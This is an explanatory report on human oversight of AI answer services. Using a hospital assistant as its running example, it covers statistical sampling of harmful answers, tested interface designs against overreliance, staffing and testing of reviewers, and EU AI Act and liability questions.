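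For a service that answers 10,000 questions a day, a rate of 1% means 100 harmful answers a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 clean answers can't establish that. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the staff would need 3,000 answers without a harmful one. If one of those were harmful, the upper limit on the rate would rise to about 1.6 in 1,000.

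The rule also assumes that the staff notice every harmful answer they read. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had the full article caught about 74% of wrong answers. If the staff did no better and found no harmful answers among 300, the limit would be 3/(300 × 0.74), or about 1.4%.

An automatic judge can help find harmful answers, but the staff still need this sample. Suppose the judge flags 800 of the 10,000 answers as suspicious and the staff read them all. They may find and count many of the worst answers, but the other 9,200 still need checking. If the staff read 300 of those at random and find nothing harmful, up to 1% of the 9,200, or about 92 answers, could still be harmful.

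## Designing the interface so that people can check

If a hospital's search service gives a harmful answer once in 200 questions, the nurse who reads that answer is the last person who can catch it. The interface can make the error easier or harder for her to catch. Designers have tried links, explanations, expressions of doubt, coloured words, warnings and enforced delays, and researchers have tested each on people who received both right and wrong answers.

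### Why rejecting more answers isn't enough

An interface can reduce overreliance simply by making people reject more answers, both right and wrong. Suppose a nurse reads 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and accepts 85 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. After the hospital adds a red warning banner, she accepts 60 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones.

The banner has halved the number of wrong answers she accepts, but she also rejects 25 more right ones, so her correct decisions have fallen from 87 to 66. Her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (*d′*) has hardly changed (0.75 before, 0.68 after), so the banner has only made her more likely to reject an answer.

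Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so they have to report both to show that a design improves it.

### Links and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. The participants wanted sources and lost trust when ChatGPT contradicted itself. The researchers then tested both observations in an experiment with 308 American adults.

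Each participant answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta also answered each one, and half its answers were wrong. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links below it, or with both the explanation and the links. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search service.

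| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes per question (right / wrong answers) | Would ask a follow-up (right / wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 / 0.89 | 71% / 65% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 / 1.05 | 28% / 28% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 / 1.39 | 34% / 47% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 / 1.44 | 13% / 26% |

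When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This was because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations made people accept more of both. Links without explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten.

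The improvement was still small. Averaged over right and wrong answers, people with links were correct 52.6% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open any. Nearly two thirds of the time, then, people opened a source and still got the question wrong. (People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect who they were.)

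Links also affected people who didn't click. In their comments, 29 participants said they had gone against Theta's answer when it came without sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". Judging an answer by whether it has links is risky outside the experiment, because a bad link could make a wrong answer look better. Kim and colleagues' links were all real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate pages, but the audits of AI Overviews found many claims that the cited pages didn't support.

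Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the service is right. If it is right a fraction *q* of the time, and people behave as they did in the experiment, their average accuracy is 0.799*q* + 0.231(1 − *q*) with both and 0.734*q* + 0.318(1 − *q*) with links alone. Adding the explanation improves average accuracy when *q* is above about 0.57. For a service that is right 90% of the time, people would average 74% with both and 69% with links alone. But they would accept 77% of the wrong answers with both and 68% with links alone, so a hospital might still prefer links alone.

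Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues hadn't planted the contradictions, so the choice of questions may explain part of the gap. They suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, but they didn't test this.

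The interface can also show quoted passages. In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who were given quoted passages caught far more errors than people who were given a model's explanation. Irons and colleagues connect this result with older research on automation, in which tools that gathered information often helped people, while tools that recommended a decision made them less likely to notice errors.

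### Doubt in words

A service can also express uncertainty about its answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, add that the effect depended on how the search engine phrased the uncertainty.

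Small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". A plain "I would answer it's" also got 68%, so people treated an answer with no stated doubt as a fairly confident one. "I'm pretty sure" got 52% and "I'm pretty certain" 80%, although most speakers would use them interchangeably. That gap may be partly noise, because the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each may come from as few as 25 responses.

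Such large effects are useful only if the model expresses doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that current models can't reliably express uncertainty and often default to confident language. A model that hedges a correct dose and asserts a wrong one would leave a nurse worse off than one that used the same tone for both. In a promising study reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, matching the wording of a model's explanations to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between how confident people were and how accurate the model was.

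### Highlights, disclaimers and hints

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing the advice. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice.

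One group saw plain advice. A second group saw advice that ended with a disclaimer beginning, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The last group got the reasoning without the answer, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

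The LSAT results below cover only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. The last column is calculated by assuming 100 pieces of good advice and 100 of bad.

| Form of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 110 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 127 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 114 |
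| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 121 |

With highlighting, people avoided 18 more pieces of bad advice but also ignored 14 more pieces of good advice, a net gain of four decisions in 200. The loss of good advice was not statistically significant, so the true net effect may be better or worse.

Of the three interventions, only the disclaimer seems to have helped with both good and bad advice. Bo and colleagues divide the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed, and on the LSAT questions this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the disclaimer (*p* = .04). This is weak evidence, because it was the only significant improvement among twelve such comparisons across the LSAT and jar tasks. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions didn't differ significantly between the groups.

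People can also score well on the ratio by ignoring most advice. Someone who follows 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice scores 2.0, higher than the disclaimer group. Yet she makes only 105 correct decisions out of 200, fewer than people given plain advice.

In the jar task, leaving out the answer reduced the share of people who moved at all towards good advice from 91% to 67%, but raised the share who resisted bad advice from 15% to 43%. People who weren't given the answer also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as those who saw the plain advice. Some may have decided that the sum wasn't worth doing.

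Highlighting also slowed people down, while the disclaimer took hardly any extra time. People found the advice less helpful with all three interventions, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. The interventions did not make people reliable judges of their own decisions. Across the LSAT groups, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored advice than after they had made the right choice.

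Highlighting may have had disappointing results because the colours reflected uncertainty about word choice rather than about facts. A model can give similar probabilities to "roughly" and "about" when either would do, and a high probability to a wrong number. Participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the colours. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting did reduce overreliance in information search, so it deserves another test with a version that marks doubtful facts.

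### General warnings and specific ones

The disclaimer's success is surprising, because most chatbots already carry a warning and other studies have found that warnings have little effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT for help with diagnosis. The standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no significant difference to how they took its advice. Another study in the review, by Spearing and colleagues, found that warnings about the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

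Bo and colleagues' disclaimer may have worked better because it told people to do something and appeared right after the advice. It was also new to them, and they saw it only four times. The researchers expect people to stop noticing a fixed disclaimer, as hospital staff stop noticing frequent false alarms.

Describing an AI's typical failures gives readers a reason to check some answers rather than others, which a general warning that every answer may be wrong does not. Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions, and Blanchard and colleagues report in their review that the descriptions improved both error detection and appropriate reliance. The review gives no effect sizes, and one study can't show that the method works for search answers.

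The audit of medical answers by Agnoli and colleagues found that the answers more often leave out something important than state something false. A hospital could tell its nurses this, and they might then look for missing warning signs, which highlighting the existing text cannot reveal.

### Answering first, or waiting

Another approach is to stop people from accepting an answer immediately. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement so that people think before they decide. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

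In the ordinary versions, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a figure for the AI's confidence. In the forcing versions, they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, people with an ordinary version followed it to the wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing version. People with the ordinary version found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those with a forcing version and 49% for those with no AI. Forcing therefore undid only some of the harm that a wrong suggestion caused. The confidence figure made no significant difference.

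Over all the meals, forcing barely changed how often people found the right ingredient (57%, compared with 56%). Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, and the averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. If that drop is real, forcing helps only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The estimate is rough, but it is a reason not to make people wait for a service that is usually right.

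The three forcing methods did not differ significantly. This is a reason to prefer the button, which takes one click, to the 30-second wait, which would add up to 25 minutes a day for somebody who asks 50 questions. Answering first is also awkward in a search, because people usually search for things they don't know. The poultry farmer, for example, can't guess whether a housing order is in force.

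Forcing helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort got better at both spotting the ingredient and choosing the best replacement, while people who don't enjoy it got better only at spotting the ingredient.

### Making a check cheaper than a guess

These results make more sense if we assume that people weigh the effort of using an aid against what they expect to gain. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea by having people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Welzel and Vincent summarise the research as showing that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make checking the advice easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it.

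The form of an explanation affects how easily people can check an AI's answer. If the AI draws its route on a maze, anybody can see whether the line goes through a wall. A paragraph that describes each turn contains the same information, but following it may take as long as solving the maze. Similarly, a search answer is easier to check if it quotes the sentence that settles the question than if it links to a 30-page report.

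By the earlier estimate, a 33-second check is worth making when an error would cost more than about $3.09. If a better layout cut the time to 10 seconds and people still caught as many errors, that threshold would fall to about 94 cents.

The percentages in the table aren't comparable across experiments, because the tasks differed and Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the advice disagreed with a person's first answer.

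| Design | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Time and satisfaction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links below the answer | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | Slower; higher ratings | One experiment; GPT-4o, since replaced |
| Explanation | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% | Little change in time; higher ratings | Several experiments agree; figures from GPT-4o, since replaced |
| First-person doubt | Less agreement overall, better accuracy | Not separated | Less confidence in the service | One experiment; fictional search engine |
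| Highlighted words | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% | Slower; lower ratings | Figures from one experiment; GPT-4o, since replaced |
| Disclaimer after the advice | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% | Little change in time; less helpful | One task in one experiment; GPT-4o, since replaced |
| Reasoning without the answer | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% | Slower; less helpful | One experiment; GPT-4o, since replaced |
| General warning | No significant change in advice-taking | Not separated | Unknown | One study of medical students |
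| Description of typical failures | More errors found | Better reliance overall | Unknown | One study, three domains |
| Answering first, waiting or clicking | 64% → 48% | Correct choices about 72% → 67% (derived) | More complex; the wait adds 30 seconds | One experiment; simulated AI |

### What a checkable answer would look like

The table doesn't strongly support any single design, but together with the effort that checking takes, it suggests some principles. A good test of them is the farmer's question about whether the law requires her to bring 40 hens indoors tonight.

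The evidence should be next to the claim. Kim and colleagues put their links in a list under the whole answer, and most participants ignored it. The farmer would do better with the sentence from the official notice beside the claim it supports, along with the publisher, the date and a link that opens the page at that sentence. The software should copy the sentence from the page, because a model asked to quote may make up the quotation. It should also make the surrounding text easy to open, since a short extract can omit an exception for small flocks.

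People should see the evidence before they see a verdict. If the service also has a second model's opinion that the claim is supported, it can hide that opinion behind a button until the farmer has read the notice. This would combine the advantage of passages over explanations with the simplest of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing methods, though nobody seems to have tested the two together.

The interface should attach each warning to a particular claim and give the reason for doubt. Notes such as "This page is 19 years old", "these two sources disagree" and "no source found for this sentence" show readers what to check. A service can work out a page's age without relying on the model's confidence, so such notes are useful even when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Warnings should also be rare, or readers will learn to ignore them.

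The service should show what it searched for and didn't find. When it answers "no order found", it could show the farmer the searches it ran, the official pages it opened, when it opened them, and any pages that failed to load. Blanchard and colleagues report that people have acted differently when told explicitly that no source data exist, though they doubt that an organisation's chatbot would provide such statements unprompted.

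The interface should add extra steps only when the stakes justify them. The farmer shouldn't have to click through anything to find out how long a hen lives. If she asks about a legal duty or a drug dose, the interface could prompt her to open the source before she copies the answer. The service can estimate the stakes from the topic, but it will often be wrong unless her question says what she is deciding.

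### Why services might not build it

People dislike being slowed down, often with good reason, because most questions don't matter much. Someone who has to prove she has read a source before she can see an actor's age will switch to another service. If that service gives no sources, the requirement will have made her worse off.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people thought the forcing versions more complex but didn't trust or like them significantly less. Participants who liked and trusted a version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Welzel and Vincent describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which people preferred automated help because it took less effort, even though they benefited less from it.

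Companies that sell these services profit when people are satisfied, but satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people can spot errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta had justified its answer. When Theta gave an explanation alone, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations with links got the highest ratings overall, so a company that went by ratings would choose that design. But people accepted 77% of the wrong answers when they saw explanations with links, compared with 68% when they saw links alone.

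A company can help users by adding good sources to its answers without losing customers. People liked answers with links much better than bare answers, and were also better at judging them. The interests of users and companies are more likely to conflict over a note that the source is old or that the search found nothing, because with such a note the service looks worse just when it is most useful.

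A company could test whether its design helps by planting known errors and measuring what share of right and wrong answers people accept, as well as how much they enjoyed using it. Participants must have agreed to take part, since nobody should receive a false drug dose for an experiment. A hospital choosing between services can ask each company for both acceptance rates, which a satisfaction score can't replace because it doesn't measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

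## Organising human review in an institution

A hospital that has chosen an AI service still has to decide who will review its answers and what reviewers can do about a bad one. Suppose the service is open to nurses and patients, and the hospital promises on its website that trained staff review the answers. The reviewer could be a nurse who checks answers against their sources and can stop a bad one, or a clerk who approves answers without checking them.

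### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective oversight depends on four conditions. A reviewer has causal power if she can change an answer or its effects. She has epistemic access if she knows enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. She has self-control if she can choose an action and carry it through, which is hard when she is exhausted or so bored that her mind wanders. Her intentions fit the role if she wants to reduce the risk.

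These conditions are a definition, not an experimental finding. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a service that gives drug doses must meet each condition more fully than one that gives visiting hours.

| Condition | At the hospital | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can hold an answer, correct it, or send a correction to someone who has already read it | Her corrections go to an inbox that nobody opens |
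| Epistemic access | She knows the subject and can see the question, the cited pages and the searches | She sees only the finished answer |
| Self-control | She has enough time for each answer, and breaks | She has to clear 60 answers an hour |
| Fitting intentions | She loses nothing by stopping an answer | Her bonus depends on how many answers she releases |

A reviewer with a target of 60 answers an hour, each containing ten claims, has six seconds per claim, which is barely enough to open a page. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's output quickly instead of examining it.

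A reviewer's other duties can also conflict with reviewing. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must both invite the best candidates to interview and guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. At the hospital, a manager who has promised that the assistant will cut the number of phone calls shouldn't decide whether to switch it off.

### Green's case against oversight rules

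*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents and concludes that most evidence contradicts their central assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People follow bad advice from algorithms, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Requiring a human reviewer can therefore make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt without making it much safer.

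Green also argues that these rules shift blame from the people who chose a system to those who operate it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators hadn't chosen to use it.

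The same thing could happen at the hospital if a reviewer with six seconds per claim approved a wrong dose. The log would record her name but not who set the target. Naming a senior manager instead doesn't necessarily help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that responsibility has to rest with somebody who understood the system and could influence it, which rules out a manager who can do neither.

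Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, and that it would be a mistake to dismiss human oversight before working out when it can succeed. Even Green cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff overrode many of the errors of a child-welfare risk tool. Sterz and colleagues also have an answer to the problem of blame, because on their account the first three conditions are what make a person morally responsible. A reviewer who had no time to open the page was not responsible for missing the error on it. If the hospital set the target and knew what it would do, the responsibility is the hospital's. (Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may work differently.)

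Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers are fallible, as democracies do with officials. His six principles include periodical mandates, collective decisions and transparency. He notes that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, so ineffective oversight can do harm by encouraging unwarranted trust in the system.

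Green's evidence also comes largely from predictions that an overseer can't check against a source, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, but checking whether a leaflet contains the words "three weeks" is much easier than writing the answer that cites it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had the full article caught about three quarters of the wrong answers. Green's pessimism is therefore less convincing for citations, although it may be justified for omissions, where the reviewer again has nothing to compare the answer with.

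Green would require a public agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system. He doesn't propose to remove people or to ban all algorithms. None of the replies weakens his demand for evidence before adoption. Green also points out that even perfect oversight can't justify a system that an agency shouldn't use. Even with excellent reviewers, the hospital might have been wrong to close a nurse-run phone line to pay for the assistant.

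### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 2,000 answers a day, with ten claims in each. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given three passages from the source took 33 seconds per judgement. At that speed, checking all 20,000 claims would take about 183 hours a day. The hospital would need 23 reviewers working eight hours each, which would cost $5,500 a day at $30 an hour.

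The real number would be higher because people need breaks. If each person checked claims for six hours of an eight-hour shift, the hospital would need 31 people on duty every day, plus others to cover weekends and holidays.

Even then, many errors would get through. If 11% of claims are unsupported, as in the audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, the service produces 2,200 unsupported claims a day. Reviewers who did as well as the people in the experiment would miss about 420 of them and object to about 2,850 supported claims.

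The hospital can use its reviewers better by dividing the answers into tiers. In this invented plan, reviewers spend 45.8 seconds on each claim, the time people needed when they had the full article, and then five minutes looking for anything important the answer leaves out.

| Tier | Answers a day | Time per answer | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes answers, before release | 100 | 12.6 minutes | 21.1 |
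| Random sample of the rest, after release | 60 | 12.6 minutes | 12.6 |
| Complaints from users | 20 | 15 minutes | 5.0 |
| Total | 180 | | 38.7 |

At six hours of checking per shift, this takes seven people. Giving all 2,000 answers the same thorough check would take about 70.

The plan depends on sorting the answers correctly. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software can help by selecting outputs for a person to review. The hospital should write the selection rules in advance and base them on subject, so that every answer about a drug dose or a possible emergency goes to a reviewer, however confident the model is. The rules will still miss some of these answers, such as the reply to a parent who asks "Can he have another spoonful?", because the question is about a dose but doesn't use the word.

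Reviewers can use the random sample to estimate how often answers about doses are wrongly classed as lower-stakes. In a 30-day month, they would read 1,800 of the 57,000 answers classed that way. If two of the 1,800 were about doses, roughly 60 more such answers probably reached users without review.

Some questions can't wait for a reviewer. If a patient describes chest pain, the service should give the emergency number immediately and not attempt a diagnosis. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for organisations that use AI in hiring, includes the question of when it would be appropriate not to use the system at all. The hospital should answer that question before it hires reviewers, because excluding a topic leaves them more time for the others.

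Complaints can reveal errors that the sample misses, but they are a poor main defence because a patient who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. Green also objects that a right to human review after a decision relies on people who have already been harmed to ask for help, and many don't know that they can.

The hospital should put a complaint button beside every answer and save each answer with its sources. When a complaint turns out to be right, staff can search the saved answers for the same mistake and contact the people who received it.

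Correcting a wrong answer leaves its cause in place. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where people look for patterns and change the system. A further layer is for enforcing legal and contractual duties. In the paper's example, a radiologist corrects an AI tool's incorrect report, while a committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients. At the hospital, a reviewer who finds that an out-of-date leaflet caused three wrong answers needs a named colleague who can remove it from the collection that day.

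### Testing the reviewers

If reviewers block very few answers, the service may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with a system as a sign of meaningful oversight, but people can disagree often and still be wrong. The hospital can find out more by planting errors among the answers sent for review, much as Huang and colleagues hid altered claims among the real ones they gave to specialists.

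To test the reviewers, staff outside the review team take thoroughly checked answers and change one thing in each. They might alter a dose, delete a warning sign, or replace a current source with one from 2006. They add these to the reviewers' queue, along with unaltered answers to measure false alarms. The reviewers know that tests happen but not when. The software must block every planted answer from release, whatever the reviewers decide.

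Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors. Her detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%, so the hospital shouldn't rank her against a colleague who caught 33. Pooled results are more useful. If seven similarly skilled reviewers together catch 210 of 280, the interval narrows to about 70% to 80%.

Testing reviewers with planted errors shows only how well they catch the kinds of error that the testers thought of. Basing some of the planted errors on real complaints helps to include kinds the testers might have missed. People also miss more errors when errors are rare, so if every third answer in the test queue is wrong, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they do in ordinary work.

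The tests can also serve as training. Sterz and colleagues cite research showing that people who encountered a system's errors in training became better at noticing them later. Reviewers should therefore see what they missed soon after each test. If managers use the scores to punish individuals, reviewers may protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, which would increase false alarms on the unaltered answers.

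For the most serious answers, the hospital may want two reviewers. If each missed 26% of wrong claims and their misses were independent, together they would miss about 7%. But each may check less carefully because the other is there. *Keeping an Eye on AI* tried out its planning template on a hiring system and found a risk that responsibility would be blurred between two designated overseers. To guard against this, the second reviewer should record her verdict before she sees the first reviewer's.

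Rotating reviewers can help keep them alert. A reviewer might spend the morning on high-stakes answers and the afternoon on complaints, where she learns how mistakes affect people. Changing the pairs of reviewers also makes it less likely that two of them will develop the same habits. The case for rotation rests mainly on research on vigilance and job design, so the hospital should check whether rotation improves its reviewers' results on planted errors.

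*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that overseers who identify with their role see their contribution as meaningful. Sterz and colleagues warn that without this sense of meaning, people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed.

The hospital should log every override, but the form can influence the decision. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who must report each override may let a doubtful output pass if she is unsure she could justify stopping it. Some agencies that Green describes require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override. A better form would make approving and stopping a claim take the same effort. To approve a high-stakes claim, the reviewer would paste in the sentence that supports it, and to stop one she would choose "contradicted", "not addressed", "out of date" or "something missing". The log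 should also record how long she had to review the claim and whether anybody later reversed her decision.

### When to withdraw the service

Besides reviewers who can stop individual answers, the hospital needs someone who can stop the whole service. Green argues that if people constantly have to override an algorithm, the right response is to improve it or, if that fails, to stop using it. This is much easier to agree to before launch than once thousands of people use the service, so the hospital should set the limit on overrides in advance.

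Suppose the hospital decides that no more than one in 200 lower-stakes answers may be seriously harmful. At that rate, the month's sample of 1,800 would contain about nine harmful answers. Reviewers who catch 75% of them would find about seven, so the hospital might suspend the service whenever they confirm seven in a month, or four if it wants a stricter limit.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of suspension at seven found | Chance of suspension at four found |
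|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6% | 44% |
| 0.5% | 51% | 90% |
| 1% | 98% | Over 99% |

With a trigger of seven, a service exactly at the limit would avoid suspension in about half of all months, while a trigger of four would often lead the hospital to suspend a service that was well within the limit. The better choice depends on what patients would use while the assistant is suspended. A hospital that still has a staffed phone line can tolerate unnecessary suspensions. If it has no such line, managers will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss the results.

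A monthly count is also too slow for some errors. One answer that could have killed somebody should be enough to close that topic the same day, and the reviewer on duty should be able to close it without asking the manager who bought the service. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* asks whether the system suspends itself when uncertainty or risk passes a set threshold. An automatic stop is useful overnight, but it can only respond to signals that the software measures, and a confident wrong answer may not produce any.

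### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

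Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use such systems. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), deployers must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

Most general search assistants fall outside Article 14. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) lists critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the high-risk uses. Looking up visiting hours or the symptoms of bird flu isn't normally a high-risk use. The hospital's assistant could become high-risk if the hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to see first.

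Adding a person who approves the results doesn't by itself take the hospital's system out of the high-risk category. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system remains high-risk if that person can't in practice overturn its output.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, which already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* gives 2 December 2026 as the date for the transparency duties in Article 50, which Blanchard and colleagues describe as requiring organisations to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable.

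An organisation that buys its software may still have a provider's duties. The Act's definition of a provider, which Sadeddine and colleagues quote, includes a public authority or other body that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that commissions a high-risk assistant and gives it the hospital's name could therefore be responsible for the assistant's design as well as for how staff use it.

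Article 14 is a weak guide to organising a review team. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the article singles out automation bias when tiredness, low motivation and other biases also affect reviewers. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much anyway. Green cites research in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output, and general warnings to users have had similarly weak effects. Sterz and colleagues also note that the article mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. For a search assistant, the input includes the question and the retrieved documents, which a reviewer needs for almost any useful check.

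*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the hospital has a stop button and a training course. Tests with planted errors would show whether anyone notices a wrong dose, but they take more expertise to run. The hospital has good reason to run them even if its assistant falls outside the high-risk category, because a wrong answer can harm a patient either way.

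### Who answers for a false statement

An organisation may be held responsible for what its chatbot tells people, whatever the AI Act requires. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case over a chatbot's misleading information, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues report that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. Correct information elsewhere on the website did not excuse the airline, so a hospital shouldn't expect a correct leaflet on its site to excuse a wrong answer from its assistant.

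The decision doesn't bind courts in other countries, and a wrong answer about a dose raises different legal questions from misleading information given to an airline's customer. But Blanchard and colleagues see a similar approach in cases where courts sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations. The courts treated these filings as failures to verify, and one ordered a lawyer to audit all her files.

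In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission issued a final order against DoNotPay, with a penalty of $193,000. The company had marketed its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. The case was about advertising, so it doesn't establish who is liable for a particular false answer, but it makes a promise such as "trained staff review every answer" risky for a hospital that reviews 180 out of 2,000 answers.

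Blanchard and colleagues conclude that a disclaimer gives an organisation only limited protection, because responsibility seems to depend on how it verified the output as well as on whether it warned people. The hospital's logs could then become evidence. They might show that the hospital corrected an error within two hours of a reviewer finding it, or that the answer stayed online after she had reported the error three times.
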